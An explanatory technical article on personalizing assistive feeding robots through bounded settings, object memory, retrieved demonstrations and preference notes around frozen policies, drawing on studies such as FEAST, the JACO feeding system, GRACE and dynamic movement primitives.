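# Personalizing assistive robots through settings, memory and skill choice instead of retraining

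## What stays fixed and what may change

An assistive robot arm does physical tasks for a person who has limited use of their own arms, such as bringing food to the mouth, handing over medicine or fetching a cup. It has to suit that person's body and home, because users differ in how far they can lean forward, how fast a fork may come towards the face and where the table stands. Engineers can fit the arm to its user by training its control program further on data from that home. They can also keep the program as they tested it and change only quantities they declared in advance, such as approach speed or the remembered place of a cup. This second approach, called bounded adaptation, lets the tests done before delivery keep some of their value.

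Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues, in *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System*, describe a six-jointed Kinova JACO arm that is mounted on the user's power wheelchair and holds a fork. One of its users, who is also a co-author, is a 43-year-old man with a spinal cord injury at the second neck vertebra. He controls his phone with a mouth-operated joystick. If the fork approaches him wrongly, he cannot push it away. He can press a stop button mounted near him or pause the arm from his phone, but he cannot use the joystick while chewing.

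Over five days at home he ate ten meals with the arm, sitting in the wheelchair on some days and lying in bed on others. A laptop, the joystick and often a hospital table were close to his face, and he compared the arm's path to threading a needle. He began every meal by checking the arm's positions against that day's arrangement. So the robot had to change from meal to meal, even though untested movements are risky for him.

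### The policy and its weights

A policy is the program that turns what a robot senses into movement. Engineers can write one by hand, and much of the JACO feeding system consists of hand-written motion code. A learned policy uses a neural network instead, and the network's weights are the numbers that determine its output for a given input. *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* (2026) gives a count of 3 billion weights for π0.5, a robot model from the company Physical Intelligence. Developers commonly set the weights by behavioral cloning, according to *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Flow-Matching Policies for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025). People steer a robot through many tasks, and training adjusts the weights until the network's output resembles what the people did. The base policy is the program as it was when it passed its tests before delivery.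 If nobody changes its weights afterwards, it is called a fixed or frozen policy.

A diffusion policy is a learned policy that produces a short run of future actions by starting from random numbers and removing the noise step by step. The robot carries out part of that run, takes new camera images and starts again. A vision-language-action model grows out of a network pretrained on images and text, so that a typed or spoken instruction becomes part of the input. *NF-VLA* (2026) lists several ways of getting movement out of such a model: RT-2 represents actions as text tokens, while π0 couples the vision-language part to a separate action network. That action network also refines noise into movement, so the two designs overlap. *DiMaS* (2026) gives the update rule:

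aₘ₊₁ = aₘ + (1/M) · f(aₘ, m, c)

Here a₀ is pure random noise, M is the number of refinement steps, f is the action network, and c is the vision-language part's encoding of the camera image, the instruction and the robot's joint state. After M steps, a is the movement. Each run starts from fresh noise, so the same weights and inputs can produce different movements.

Fine-tuning is further training on new data, here from one user or one home. It changes some or all of the model's weights. Since every output depends on the weights, fine-tuning to correct one movement can also alter others that the user was content with, and loss of earlier skills is a known risk. Fine-tuning can also work well. In *RICL* (2025), a method for teaching a robot new tasks from 10 to 20 demonstrations, updating the weights on those demonstrations improved performance more than using the same demonstrations without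 changing the weights. But fine-tuning an assistive robot produces a different program from the one that passed the tests, so someone has to test the new one.

### Four quantities around a frozen policy

Bounded adaptation fits in one line:

action = policy(observation; settings, object memory, retrieved demonstrations, notes), with the weights constant

In symbols, this is a = π(o; s, m, d, n; θ), where θ stands for the weights. Fine-tuning changes θ, while bounded adaptation keeps θ fixed and changes s, m, d and n. The formula describes the robot as a whole, and these four quantities enter at different points in the system.

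A setting is a named quantity that can differ from user to user. In the JACO system, users set how far from the mouth the fork stops, how fast it moves there, and whether the robot waits for their go-ahead between steps. These values go to the motion planner and the controller, so they need not pass through a neural network. Settings can also specify the goal, duration or size of a motion primitive, which is a reusable movement with a stored shape. A setting's permitted range is the set of values that the software accepts from anyone. For instance, *FEAST* (Jenamani, Silver and colleagues, 2025) allows only low, medium or high for the speed of picking up a bite.

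Object location memory is a record of which objects the robot has seen, where and when. It supplies a target before the robot moves. The robot then looks or reaches toward the recorded location, and the policy takes over.

A stored demonstration is a recorded segment of observations and the matching actions. Retrieval means finding the stored segments most similar to the present situation and giving them to the policy. Liu, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Retrieval Help?*, show how this changes the policy's inputs. An ordinary vision-language-action model draws its action from π(images, joint state, instruction). With retrieval, it draws from π(retrieved examples, images, joint state, instruction), where each example contains its own images, joint state, instruction and expert action. The network receives these examples as input at every time step. *RICL* reports that models pretrained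 by imitation do not naturally acquire the ability to use retrieved examples, so its developers add it with a round of training before freezing the weights.

A preference note is a short text that records what a user wants and persists between sessions. A language model can read the note and propose a value for a setting, a planner can use it to choose between candidate plans, or the system can add it to the instruction for a vision-language-action model. How the note is used matters more for safety than what it contains.

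### Fixed weights do not mean fixed behavior

A model with constant weights produces the same spread of possible actions whenever its inputs are the same, but its behavior may change greatly when the inputs change. *Rephrase Before You Act* (Watts and Cui, 2026) measured the effect of rewording instructions to frozen models in simulated tabletop tasks. π0.5 succeeded in 100% of runs when told to "switch on the stove" but in 2% when told to "switch on the hot plate". With π0, an earlier model whose training had already included reworded instructions, dropping the word "purple" from a request about an eggplant reduced success from 69% to 8%.

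Watts and Cui were searching for such cases, so these figures are extremes, not averages. But large gaps were common on tasks from π0.5's fine-tuning set, where 44% of the pairs of near-identical wordings they tried showed a significant gap of at least 18 percentage points, compared with only 5% on other tasks.

That 5% is less reassuring than it looks, because on the unfamiliar tasks π0.5 succeeded about half the time whether the wording was standard, natural or deliberately convoluted. Watts and Cui suspect that the policy responds to language only where it has been trained to. *Colosseum V2* (2026) similarly suggests that ACT, another learned policy, may ignore the instruction, since its success fell by less than 1% under paraphrase. In the same benchmark, the two-armed version of π0.5 lost 63.6% of its success rate under paraphrase and 91.2% when random English words replaced the instruction.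 Both patterns are a problem for preference notes, because a policy that responds to text can react sharply to a single word, and one that is unaffected by wording will probably ignore the note too.

A failed task in a simulator does not show that a robot would move dangerously. *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026) reports behavior closer to that risk. Given the vague instruction to put the apple away, π0.5 moved the arm at random instead of toward the apple. This only wastes time on an empty table, but it could be dangerous when the robot is holding a fork near somebody's face. Nobody would have tested that movement, even though the model's weights had not changed since they passed testing.

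Demonstrations have a comparable effect. Liu and colleagues tested one model, without changing its weights, on 25 simulated tasks with ten starting scenes each. It succeeded in 40.0% of trials when the robot retrieved the four examples whose camera images were most similar to the current one, and in 26.0% when it drew four at random. The gain varied across tasks, and an interval that accounts for this variation just includes zero. The retrieval also confused two tasks, which is more relevant to home use. Putting a bowl in the bottom drawer of a cabinet and putting it on top of the cabinet begin with nearly the same image, and the similarity search returned examples of one task during the other. Those examples showed sound movements but could lead the robot to put the bowl in the wrong place.

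### Hard limits and soft guidance

A hard limit is a restriction that is enforced outside the learned policy and blocks any action that would break it. In the feeding system of Nanavati and colleagues, the controller aborts the motion if the fork's force sensor measures more than 1 newton, roughly the weight of 100 grams, as the fork approaches the face. A separate watchdog program checks 60 times a second that the force sensor and the stop button are connected and that nobody has pressed the button. If no all-clear message arrives from the watchdog for half a second, the arm stops. These checks work the same way however the robot chose the movement.

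Soft guidance makes a preferred action more likely without excluding the others. Retrieved examples and any text that goes into the network are soft guidance. In *RAG-Diff*, Ye, Ha and colleagues (2026) steer a frozen diffusion policy with stored examples and user constraints. They classify these constraints as soft guidance and say that real deployment should add hard guardrails.

A numeric setting with a permitted range is a hard limit on that number. If the software rejects every approach speed above the tested maximum, neither an impatient user nor a language model's misreading can set a higher one. But the range limits only that quantity. A one-newton limit restricts how hard the fork presses, not whether it presses on the lip or the eyelid. The man in the home study had this problem when some lighting made face detection so unreliable that he did not want the arm approaching his eyes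 on its own, so he steered it to his mouth himself.

The four quantities differ in how much of their effect a check can catch. From tightest to loosest:

| Quantity | What software or a person can check beforehand | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Settings | Whether each value lies in its permitted range | Combinations of values that nobody tried together |
| Object location memory | Whether the remembered point lies in an allowed zone that the arm can reach | Whether the object is still there |
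| Retrieved demonstrations | Which recordings enter the store | What the network does with a recording in a new scene |
| Preference notes | The wording, if the user reads and approves it | How a network responds to that wording |

Settings rank first only when their ranges are narrow. The JACO system gives users full control of three arm positions, each made up of six joint angles, and the planner's collision checks provide most of the limits. Demonstrations rank above notes because each one records a movement that a robot actually made, and the store is finite, so engineers can review all of it. They can't list every sentence a user might write. Ranking demonstrations above notes is a judgement, since the experiments on wording and on retrieval used different models and different selections of tasks.

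A note ranks higher in the table if it influences the robot's decision in a safer way. In *Coloring Between the Lines* (Silver, Jenamani and colleagues, 2025), the robot searches for a plan that satisfies two sets of constraints. Programmers write the set C, which covers matters such as collisions and the arm's reach and is the same for every user. The set P is personal. It includes a number between 0 and 1 for how much the user minds the arm blocking their view, and a text summary of which sauces they like, which a language model consults. Because every plan must satisfy both C and P, the text can only narrow the choice among plans that C already allows, whatever it contains. If no plan is left, the robot uses a default fallback. The guarantee is only as good as C. The method also limits flexibility, because a note can influence only the choices for which engineers built a constraint.

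### What "validated" can mean

Calling a policy validated means claiming that it performed specific tasks under specific conditions with a specific failure rate. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025) is an example of careful validation. The team compared diffusion policies trained on many tasks with policies trained on one, using blind, randomized trials on real robots and in simulation, and reported the statistical confidence of the results.

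Trials with disabled users are smaller, so their results need more caution. On a university campus, six people each ate one meal with the JACO arm. The fork picked up food in 65% to 88% of attempts, depending on the person. It then stopped where the person could eat the bite every time for five participants and 94% of the time for the sixth. The five ate 122 bites between them without a failed approach, but at 95% confidence this is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.4%, even if the attempts were independent. At 25 bites a meal, that would be about three failed approaches in five meals.

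The conditions matter as much as the count. The campus participants used the arm without learning about its customization features. In the home, where there were reflections, backlight and a tilting bed, the arm brought at least 80% of bites to the mouth without manual control in only six of ten meals. Success under one kind of change also does not reliably predict success under another. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) tested released robot models, without adapting them, on reworded instructions and found success rates from 51% to 82%. One model ranked second for robustness to other disturbances but fifth for robustness to rewording.

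Under bounded adaptation, personal quantities such as speed settings and stored notes are part of the test conditions. A failure rate measured at medium speed with no notes on file applies only to that combination. Engineers can extend it across the permitted range of a numeric setting by testing both ends and points between them. For notes that go straight into a network, they can only test a sample of the sentences a user might write, and in the experiments of Watts and Cui, changing a single word was enough to make results from the sample no longer apply.

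## Deciding which behaviors a user may change, and within what limits

Designers must decide which settings to offer before they can test them. If they offer too few, some users are left with movements that do not suit them, but each added setting creates more combinations to test. Jenamani and colleagues made this choice for FEAST, a feeding robot whose seven-jointed arm can hold a fork, a mug with a straw or a mouth wiper. They interviewed people who need help with eating, turned many of the requests into settings with fixed ranges, and logged what two people changed while eating at home. Their procedure is a good model for other designers, who can also learn from where it failed.

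### What people asked for

The team recruited 19 people aged 20 to 62 with conditions such as cerebral palsy, multiple sclerosis, muscular dystrophy and spinal cord injury. Two co-authors who also need help with eating, Aimee Whitneck and Benjamin Howe, brought the total to 21. Each conversation was a 90-minute video call.

The interviewers showed participants videos of the robot in situations that differed in the person's abilities, habits or surroundings. In one sequence, the robot stops the fork just outside the mouth and the person leans forward to eat. The same movement fails with someone who can hardly move their neck. In the last video, the robot succeeds by placing the food inside that person's mouth. The interviewers then asked participants what needs their own abilities might create.

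The answers contained 46 types of request, which the team sorted into seven categories: mealtime tasks, signals from person to robot, signals from robot to person, hardware, picking up food, bringing it to the mouth, and a miscellaneous group that includes speed. People who raised the same subject often wanted opposite things. One wanted the arm to move as fast as possible until just before it reached the head, while another, who has a tracheostomy, has to eat slowly. One wanted the robot to choose bites itself during social meals, but another felt that pressing a switch and then waiting took control away.

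Disagreement like this is a good reason to make a behavior a setting, because no default would suit both people. Participants also expected their own answers to change, over a day as they tired and over years as a disease progressed. The settings a technician chose at installation would therefore go out of date.

### Behavior trees with exposed settings

FEAST's skills, such as picking up a bite or bringing a tool to the mouth, are behavior trees, which are robot programs laid out as branching diagrams of small steps called nodes. The lowest nodes are single actions or checks, such as looking at the plate or waiting for an open mouth. The nodes above them control the order. A sequence node runs its steps in order and stops if one fails, while a fallback node tries the next step when one fails. An engineer can see the order of the steps and insert a new one without rewriting the rest. Nanavati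 and colleagues also used behavior trees in their JACO system, partly because they are readable.

Jenamani and colleagues added settings to the nodes. Each has a plain name, a description that a language model can use, and a set of permitted values. They give three examples from the tree for picking up a bite:

| Setting | Permitted values | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | low, medium, high | How fast the arm moves |
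| Time to wait before auto-continue | 5 to 100 seconds | How long the robot waits for an answer before it goes ahead |
| Ask user for confirmation | true, false | Whether the web page asks the user before the robot proceeds |

These ranges are easy to reason about. Engineers can try all three speeds, and although the waiting time has many possible values, none of them changes the arm's path.

A separate planner decides which skills to run and in what order. If the user asks for a drink while the robot is holding the fork, the planner has the arm put the fork away, pick up the mug and bring it over. Each skill has conditions that must hold before it starts. For example, the gripper must be empty before the arm picks up a tool. Changing a skill's speed does not change these conditions.

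### From a sentence to a new value

Users can speak or type a request. During a dinner with a companion, Whitneck asked for the automatic waiting time on the web page to go up to 100 seconds. By default the robot repeats the last bite or sip if it gets no answer within ten seconds, which is not long in the middle of a conversation. The request went through five steps:

1. A language model, GPT-4o, receives the request with a short description of the situation, the behavior trees and the form its answer must take. It returns structured updates. Here one update amounted to "bite pickup, waiting time, 100", and others concerned drinking and wiping.
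2. Ordinary code checks the form of the answer and whether every node and setting in it exists. After an error, the software sends the details back to the model and tries again, up to three times. Whitneck's update for wiping failed because of a problem with the setting's name.
3. The code compares each value with its permitted range. The value 100 is the top of the published range, so it passes. A value of 101 would not.
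4. The software writes the accepted values into the trees and leaves the rest unchanged.
5. The language model turns the updates and their outcomes into a short message. Whitneck read that the waiting time was now 100 seconds for bites and drinks, and that the change for wiping had not gone through.

The language model never commands the arm in this process. If it misreads a request, the result is a wrong value from the permitted range or a refusal. This is the main safety argument for the design, and it holds only if every permitted value is safe. Jenamani and colleagues write that they chose the ranges carefully enough to guarantee this.

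The message to Whitneck was wrong in one respect, because a bug had left one of the timers at its old value and an experimenter had to set it to 100 seconds by hand. Even that was too short. Whitneck kept watching the countdown while trying to follow the conversation, and would set it much longer next time, which the published range does not allow. The five-second minimum plausibly serves safety by giving the user time to object before the arm moves, but the maximum has no obvious safety purpose.

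### Why users can add only three kinds of step

A user can also ask to add a step to a tree, but the step can only be a pause, a wait for a gesture or a retreat to a resting position. Only the retreat moves the arm, so the software permits it from a limited set of arm positions that the team has tested. Whitneck asked the arm to move back after every bite because it was between the two diners, and the software added the step for the fork but not for the mug or the wiper.

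A language model that can choose steps freely could assemble a sequence that nobody has tried. A step that is harmless in its usual place might be dangerous in a new one. For instance, raising the arm is fine above a plate, but not while the fork is in someone's mouth. A range check cannot catch this, because each value would still be permitted. Restricting the steps themselves avoids the problem, but also means refusing some requests that would have been safe.

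FEAST is more permissive about gestures. A user can invent one by recording three to five examples of it and three to five examples of other movements. GPT-4o then writes a short program that recognizes the gesture from head tracking. No engineer reviewed this code before the robot was delivered. But the program can only report whether the gesture occurred, so it affects when a transfer starts or ends, not where the arm goes.

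Timing can still matter a lot when the tool is a fork. Howe created two gestures, an open mouth and a still head, each held for five seconds. The interface showed 83% accuracy for each, apparently on the same recordings used to build the detectors. With so few examples, that could mean one mistake in six examples. In a separate test, three people without disabilities imitated eight gestures while straps restricted their movement. Detectors with personal thresholds reached an F1 score of 0.90, compared with 0.63 for detectors without them. A score of 1 means no missed or false detections.

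### How much of the list FEAST covers

Jenamani and colleagues report that FEAST can meet 36 of the 46 types of request. By their count, the system built by Nanavati and colleagues can meet 17, and FLAIR, an earlier feeding system by some of the FEAST team, can meet 15.

Their appendix names the ten that FEAST does not cover. Five would need new skills or equipment: wiping the mouth of a person who stays still, noticing food residue on the face, keeping the meal warm, picking up finger food and responding to eye gaze. A sixth is using different button-press patterns for different commands. FEAST also does not learn preferences over the long term, and its movements were not designed specifically to look acceptable around other people. The last two are adjusting the arm's fixed positions and switching between saved arrangements for different places, both of which the JACO system lets its user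 do.

The count is a rough guide. The team that built FEAST assessed all three systems and gave every type of request the same weight. It also counted drinking and mouth wiping, which are tasks rather than settings, so a robot that only feeds scores lower. One entry in the table looks mistaken, because it lists the JACO system as unable to detect that a bite is over, while according to the explanation beside it, all three systems can. Nanavati and colleagues describe a detector that lets the arm withdraw once the fork is empty, so 18 may be the fairer number.

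### Six meals at home

In January 2025 Whitneck and Howe used FEAST in their own homes over five days. Each ate an introductory meal, then one without distractions, one in front of the television and one with a companion. Whitneck has multiple sclerosis, works a tablet with the left arm and leans forward to take a bite. Howe has a spinal cord injury and very little head movement. He controls a pointer with a reflective dot on his nose, and the robot has to place food inside his mouth.

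The arm picked up food in 89% of attempts and delivered it in 93%, averaged over the five meals with solid food. These averages leave out Howe's lunch, which was a protein shake. In total, 106 of 122 pickups and 70 of 76 transfers succeeded. Both users finished their plates or ate until they were full, and both rated the mental effort well below a published average for such ratings.

Experimenters intervened 18 times. Eight interventions concerned the web interface, seven the hardware, two the robot's skills and one the personalization software (Whitneck's timer). The count excludes some events that the team logged as "pseudo-interventions", such as when an experimenter stopped the robot because the food had moved away while Whitneck was taking a bite. The team also logged two falls of the arm, probably caused by a voltage drop, which no range of settings can protect against. One fall happened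 during Howe's shake and the other during a meal that the team abandoned and left out of the six.

The users also asked the experimenters 20 questions, several of them about how to word a request. The hardest change to get right was how the robot detects the end of a sip. Whitneck leaned down to reach the straw, and the robot mistook this for the nod that means "finished" and took the drink away too soon. Whitneck asked to use a button instead when taking a sip, but the language model applied the change to the fork and the wiper as well as the mug. Whitneck then asked the system two questions about how transfers end and made three more requests, none of which had the intended effect. The fifth request worked. It named all three tools and specified sensors for the fork and the button for sips and wipes.

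None of the safety checks could have caught this mistake, since the button is a permitted choice for every tool. Whitneck could correct it because the system reported what it had changed. But these reports come from a language model too, and they were not always accurate.

FEAST had a single dipping depth for everything on the plate. Whitneck wanted more ranch dressing on the potato wedges and less on the chicken, so Whitneck had to keep changing the depth between bites. Howe ran into the same limit when he asked the robot not to dip his apple slices in ketchup. The robot replied that it would dip apples only lightly, but did not mention that this change would have affected his chicken as well. The depth was not the cause of Howe's problem, because he had been selecting the ketchup by mistake.

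Jenamani and colleagues suggest that the robot should adjust such values to the food on the plate. This would solve Whitneck's problem, but each food would then have its own value to test and remember.

Both users had helped to develop the system, and the team acknowledges that this may have made it easier for them. An occupational therapist who had not helped to develop it provided a limited check. After reading the categories from the interviews, the therapist invented ten situations, such as one in which a user cannot open their mouth wide and needs the food turned on the fork. The therapist rated personalization 5 out of 5 for success and 4.6 for ease, and preferred the personalized version to the default in all ten situations.

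The changes took 13 requests, two questions to the system and two interventions by experimenters. Eight situations needed only one request each. In a ninth, the therapist wanted the robot to bring the food without waiting for an open mouth. Twice the software instead removed a confirmation page and reported that it would now feed automatically. A user who believed that report would misunderstand what makes the fork move.

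In the tenth, the therapist asked for the wiper to come within 3 centimeters of the face, and the range check rejected the request. When asked how close the wiper could come, the system gave 15 centimeters, although in the home study it had accepted 7 for all three tools. That answer was wrong unless the team had changed the limits in between. Displaying the stored range on a screen would have avoided the error.

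### Menus instead of sentences

Nanavati and colleagues gave their user a menu of predefined settings that he could change directly, without a language model. After changing a value, he could immediately test the arm's resulting movement, before there was food on the fork. He adjusted the resting position this way until the arm stayed well clear of his computer, and the position from which the camera detects his face until detection became reliable. When reflections on his forehead still interfered with detection, he had a caregiver put a cap on his head.

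He also used the menu in a way its designers had not anticipated. When face detection failed, steering the fork manually took several separate movements, so he chose a resting position from which one button press would turn a single joint and bring the fork to his mouth. FEAST would not have allowed this, since only experimenters can adjust its fixed positions. But his solution also created a new movement toward the face that nobody had tested before delivery. Giving users a wide range of choices lets them solve problems the engineers did not foresee, and it makes safety depend more on the hard limits.

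He could not change some behaviors and did not want to control others. The fork kept approaching at eye level whatever he tried. When the researchers showed him the robot's map of surrounding obstacles and discussed how he might edit it, he told them to "totally automate that". The robot needs the map to avoid collisions, but it is not a good setting to give someone who is about to eat. He described the menu as "the sweet spot" because he did not want to type code.

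In the FEAST study, experimenters did much of this work. For each new scene, they entered the table height and the expected position of the user's head, and adjusted the arm's fixed positions so the camera could see the plate, the drink and the user's face. This preparation partly explains FEAST's good results at home, so comparing them directly with the JACO meals would be unfair.

No study has given the same users both a menu and a language interface. With a menu, users get exactly the value they choose, but they must find the setting and know what it does. They can describe a change in a sentence without knowing the setting's name, but the software may misinterpret it. An interface could combine the two by letting users find a setting with language and showing them the old value, the new value and the permitted range.

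### Fitting a limit to one person's body

A range that works for most people may exclude someone who needs a value just outside it. FEAST's minimum distance between tool and mouth was 7 centimeters, but Whitneck could not eat at that distance, so an experimenter lowered it to 6 during the meal. The change is described in the log as necessary, but no test at the new distance is recorded there. It would be better to work out such limits before the meal, from what is known about the person's body.

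Liu, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *GRACE*, do this for handing objects to a person. They predict which arm positions somebody can reach without help. For a user u, this set is

Θᵤ = {θ : θ is reachable for user u}

where θ consists of four joint angles in the right arm, three at the shoulder and one at the elbow. Measuring the set directly takes a room with motion-capture cameras. Occupational therapists, however, already score arm function with standard tests, in which a person grasps blocks, pours water or touches the top of their head. GRACE predicts the reachable set from those scores.

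One small neural network condenses the scores into four numbers, zᵤ. A second network takes these numbers and a candidate arm position and estimates whether the person can reach it. The robot then chooses a handover point among the positions that pass a threshold t:

allowed(u) = {θ : P(reachable | zᵤ, θ) ≥ t}

The conservative version sets t at 0.95. The optimistic version accepts the network's ordinary yes-or-no prediction, so the person has to reach further. In simulated handover, dressing, bathing and exercise tasks, the optimistic version left more of the action to the person but failed more often. The choice of t therefore depends partly on what the user values. A user who wants to keep using their arm may prefer occasional failures to a robot that always brings the object into their hand.

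To train the networks, the team attached resistance bands to 11 volunteers in their twenties, in arrangements an occupational therapist helped design. Each volunteer went through four conditions, one without bands, which gave 43 usable records. The predictions for volunteers and conditions left out of training were significantly better than those of a model without the scores.

Five of the volunteers then put the bands on again and took a remote control, a pill bottle and a water bottle from a real robot. The team compared the optimistic version of GRACE with two simple rules, one assuming everybody can reach 10 centimeters from a resting position and the other 30. Participants grasped the object more often with GRACE than with the 30-centimeter rule, though they rated GRACE slightly lower for safety, which meant how close the gripper came to the hand. GRACE did better than the 10-centimeter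 rule on safety, physical effort and the sense of using one's own abilities.

Most importantly for setting personal limits, Liu and colleagues found no evidence that the scores improved the model's predictions when they trained it on people with one condition and tested it on another person with the same condition. GRACE may distinguish a typical stroke pattern from a typical shoulder injury without distinguishing two people who have had strokes. The data also came from people without disabilities who imitated them, although the therapist judged the imitation close. The predictions are good enough to suggest a starting value that the user or a therapist can correct, but too uncertain to serve as a hard limit.

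Therapy scores also don't cover the neck and mouth, which matter most in feeding. In FEAST, experimenters instead record directly where the user's head can be, and the robot goes into a safe state if it detects a face anywhere else. Both kinds of limit need to be dated. Therapy scores remain informative while a condition is stable, but someone with a progressive disease needs to be reassessed from time to time.

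### A checklist for admitting a setting

No published standard tells engineers which settings to offer. The experience with FEAST, the JACO system and GRACE suggests four questions for each candidate.

1. Who needs it? Interviews should show that people want different values, or that somebody cannot use the robot at the default. If one person needs several values within a meal, as Whitneck did for dipping, a single number is the wrong design.
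2. What is its safe range? Engineers should be able to name the harm that each end of the range prevents and the test that supports it. An end that prevents no harm can move outward. The user may choose a value, but changing the limit itself should require someone with the authority to test it.
3. What is its default? A new user will start there, and so will anyone whose settings the robot fails to load, so the default should be cautious even if most people later change it. FEAST stops outside the mouth unless the user asks for transfer inside it. Whitneck suggested letting users describe where they are eating, so that the robot could propose a set of starting values.
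4. How is it undone? FEAST's users reversed a change by making another request, which the language model could misread in turn. A button that restores the previous values would be more reliable. It also has to work when the user cannot see the screen. Howe was once unable to check which gesture the robot was waiting for, because the wiper was at his mouth.

The table applies the questions to three of FEAST's settings. The entries in the last three columns are proposals, except for FEAST's own defaults for the first and third settings and the figures from the FEAST study.

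| Setting | Who needs it | Safe range | Default | How it is undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting time before the robot continues | People who talk during meals or eat slowly | At least 5 seconds, so that the user can object; no safety reason for a maximum of 100 | 10 seconds | One press restores the previous time |
| Distance between tool and mouth | People who cannot lean far forward | No closer than a distance tested with this person; 7 centimeters was too far for Whitneck | The largest distance at which this person can eat | The arm backs away first, then restores the old distance |
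| Starting a transfer without an open-mouth signal | People who cannot give the signal reliably | On or off; on only if the user can stop the arm while eating | Off | Pressing stop also turns the signal back on |

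## Adjusting movements through parameterized motion primitives

The robot's software has to turn settings such as speed and stopping distance into movements, and motion primitives are one way to do this. A person demonstrates a movement, and the robot can then repeat it toward a different mouth position or at a different pace. But engineers need to know how changing one setting alters the rest of the path, because a permitted value can still produce a movement that nobody has tested.

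Wong, Thamrongaphichartkul and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Based Robotic Feeding Using Dynamic Movement Primitives*, built a feeding arm with motion primitives. One person scooped food and brought it to the mouth once while a motion-capture system recorded the spoon's position and tilt. The team split the recording into a scooping movement and a feeding movement and stored each as a primitive. Before the arm moves, a camera locates the user's mouth, which becomes the goal of the feeding movement, and a printed tag on the tray marks where to scoop. The team showed that a seven-jointed Kinova arm could carry out the whole sequence, but did not measure how often it succeeds.

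### A spring with a learned push

Wong and colleagues used dynamic movement primitives, which compute a movement as if a spring were pulling the spoon to its goal while a learned push bends the path on the way. Ginesi, Sansonetto and Fiorini (2019), in *Overcoming Some Drawbacks of Dynamic Movement Primitives*, give the original equations. For one axis, with a dot marking a rate of change, they are:

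τ·v̇ = K(g − y) − D·v + (g − y₀)·f(x)

τ·ẏ = v

τ·ẋ = −α·x

y is the position, y₀ the start and g the goal. τ sets the duration, and v is the speed multiplied by τ. The spring term K(g − y) pulls harder the further the position is from the goal, and the damping term D·v opposes the motion. With D = 2√K, these two terms alone would bring the position to the goal without overshooting.

The forcing term f is the learned push:

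f(x) = x · Σ wᵢψᵢ(x) / Σ ψᵢ(x)

Each ψᵢ is a bell-shaped curve centered on one part of the movement, and the weight wᵢ sets how strong the push is there. To find the weights, the software puts the demonstrated positions, speeds and accelerations into the first equation, solves it for f and fits the weights to the result. *Dynamic Movement Primitives in Robotics* (Saveriano, Abu-Dakka and colleagues, 2021) reproduces a smooth one-second movement with ten weights. The weights stay fixed when a user changes a setting, as the network weights do in a frozen policy.

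The variable x, called the phase, replaces the clock. It starts at 1 and decays toward 0. With α = 4, it falls to 0.14 halfway through the movement and to 0.02 at the end. Because f contains x as a factor, the push fades out and the spring and damper finish the movement. Saveriano and colleagues note that this rapid decay requires large weights to reproduce the last part of a demonstration accurately. They describe two alternatives, one of which decreases linearly. In feeding, the last part of the movement is the approach to the mouth, so a phase that decays more evenly may be the better choice.

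Two of the quantities work naturally as settings, because g determines where the movement ends and τ determines how long it takes. Doubling τ halves every speed and quarters every acceleration, while the spoon follows the same path.

### What the equations guarantee

If τ and α are positive, the damping is set as above and the goal does not move, the computed position converges to the goal and the speed to zero. This holds for any finite weights because the push decays to zero. Even a badly learned primitive therefore reaches the goal, although it may take a strange route.

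The guarantee applies only to the computed position. The real arm may lag behind it or hit something, and the goal may be wrong if the mouth's position was estimated incorrectly from the camera image. Saveriano and colleagues describe a mechanism called phase stopping, which slows the decay of x when the arm strays from the computed position, so that the push does not run ahead of the arm. Another mechanism moves the goal gradually to a new place instead of letting it jump. In Wong and colleagues' system, the goal stays fixed once the arm has started, so the arm cannot react if the person turns away or closes their mouth. They plan to add continuous tracking and to withdraw the spoon when the mouth closes.

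The equations also don't guarantee a safe path. In *Constrained Dynamic Movement Primitives for Safe Learning of Motor Skills*, Shaw, Jha and colleagues (2022) warn that a new start or goal can make a robot collide with itself or its surroundings. They demonstrated a movement in an empty workspace and then put a box in the way, and the unmodified primitive produced a path that hit the box.

### Duration, speed and acceleration

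Users usually ask for a faster or slower arm, but a primitive has a duration setting, so the software has to convert one into the other. A minimum-jerk movement makes a convenient example. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, and keeping it low gives a smooth start and stop. Over a distance L and a duration T, with u = t/T, the position is

y(t) = L(10u³ − 15u⁴ + 6u⁵)

and the speed is (L/T) · 30u²(1 − u)². The speed peaks halfway, at 1.875 · L/T. A reach of 0.30 m in 3 s therefore peaks at 1.875 × 0.30 / 3 = 0.19 m/s.

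Suppose, for illustration, that the arm's speed is capped at 0.25 m/s, the highest speed engineers have tested. The shortest permitted duration for the reach is then 1.875 × 0.30 / 0.25 = 2.25 s. Over a fixed distance, peak acceleration is inversely proportional to the square of the duration, so shortening the reach from 3 s to 2.25 s raises it by a factor of (3/2.25)² = 1.78, from 0.19 to 0.34 m/s². A user who asks for a third more speed therefore gets 78% more acceleration, which makes soup more likely to spill from a full spoon.

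The minimum of 2.25 s is valid only for this distance. If the user sits further back and the reach grows to 0.40 m, the same duration produces a peak speed of 0.33 m/s, well over the speed cap, and the movement would need at least 3 s. Software that stores 2.25 s as a fixed minimum would therefore allow movements that are too fast. It should instead store the speed and acceleration caps and calculate the shortest allowed duration for each new goal. An algorithm that chooses settings for the user needs the same limit.

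### Changing the speed of a commercial arm by voice

Obi is a commercial feeding robot with a six-jointed arm, a spoon and four bowls. Its users normally press one button to choose a bowl and another to take a scoop, and the arm follows paths that the manufacturer programmed. Padmanabha, Karachiwalla and colleagues (2024), in *VoicePilot*, added speech control. The language model GPT-3.5 Turbo turned each spoken request into a short program that could call up the existing movements and change three variables:

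| Variable | Original range | Original default |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0 to 80 degrees per second | 30 |
| Acceleration | 0 to 250 degrees per second squared | 100 |
| Scoop depth | normal or deep | normal |

In *Towards an LLM-Based Speech Interface for Robot-Assisted Feeding*, Yuan, Karachiwalla and colleagues (2024) set the arm's maximum speed below the 120 degrees per second it can reach, because they found that full speed risked spilling food. Ordinary code clipped any speed outside the permitted range to the nearest permitted value, whereas FEAST rejects such requests.

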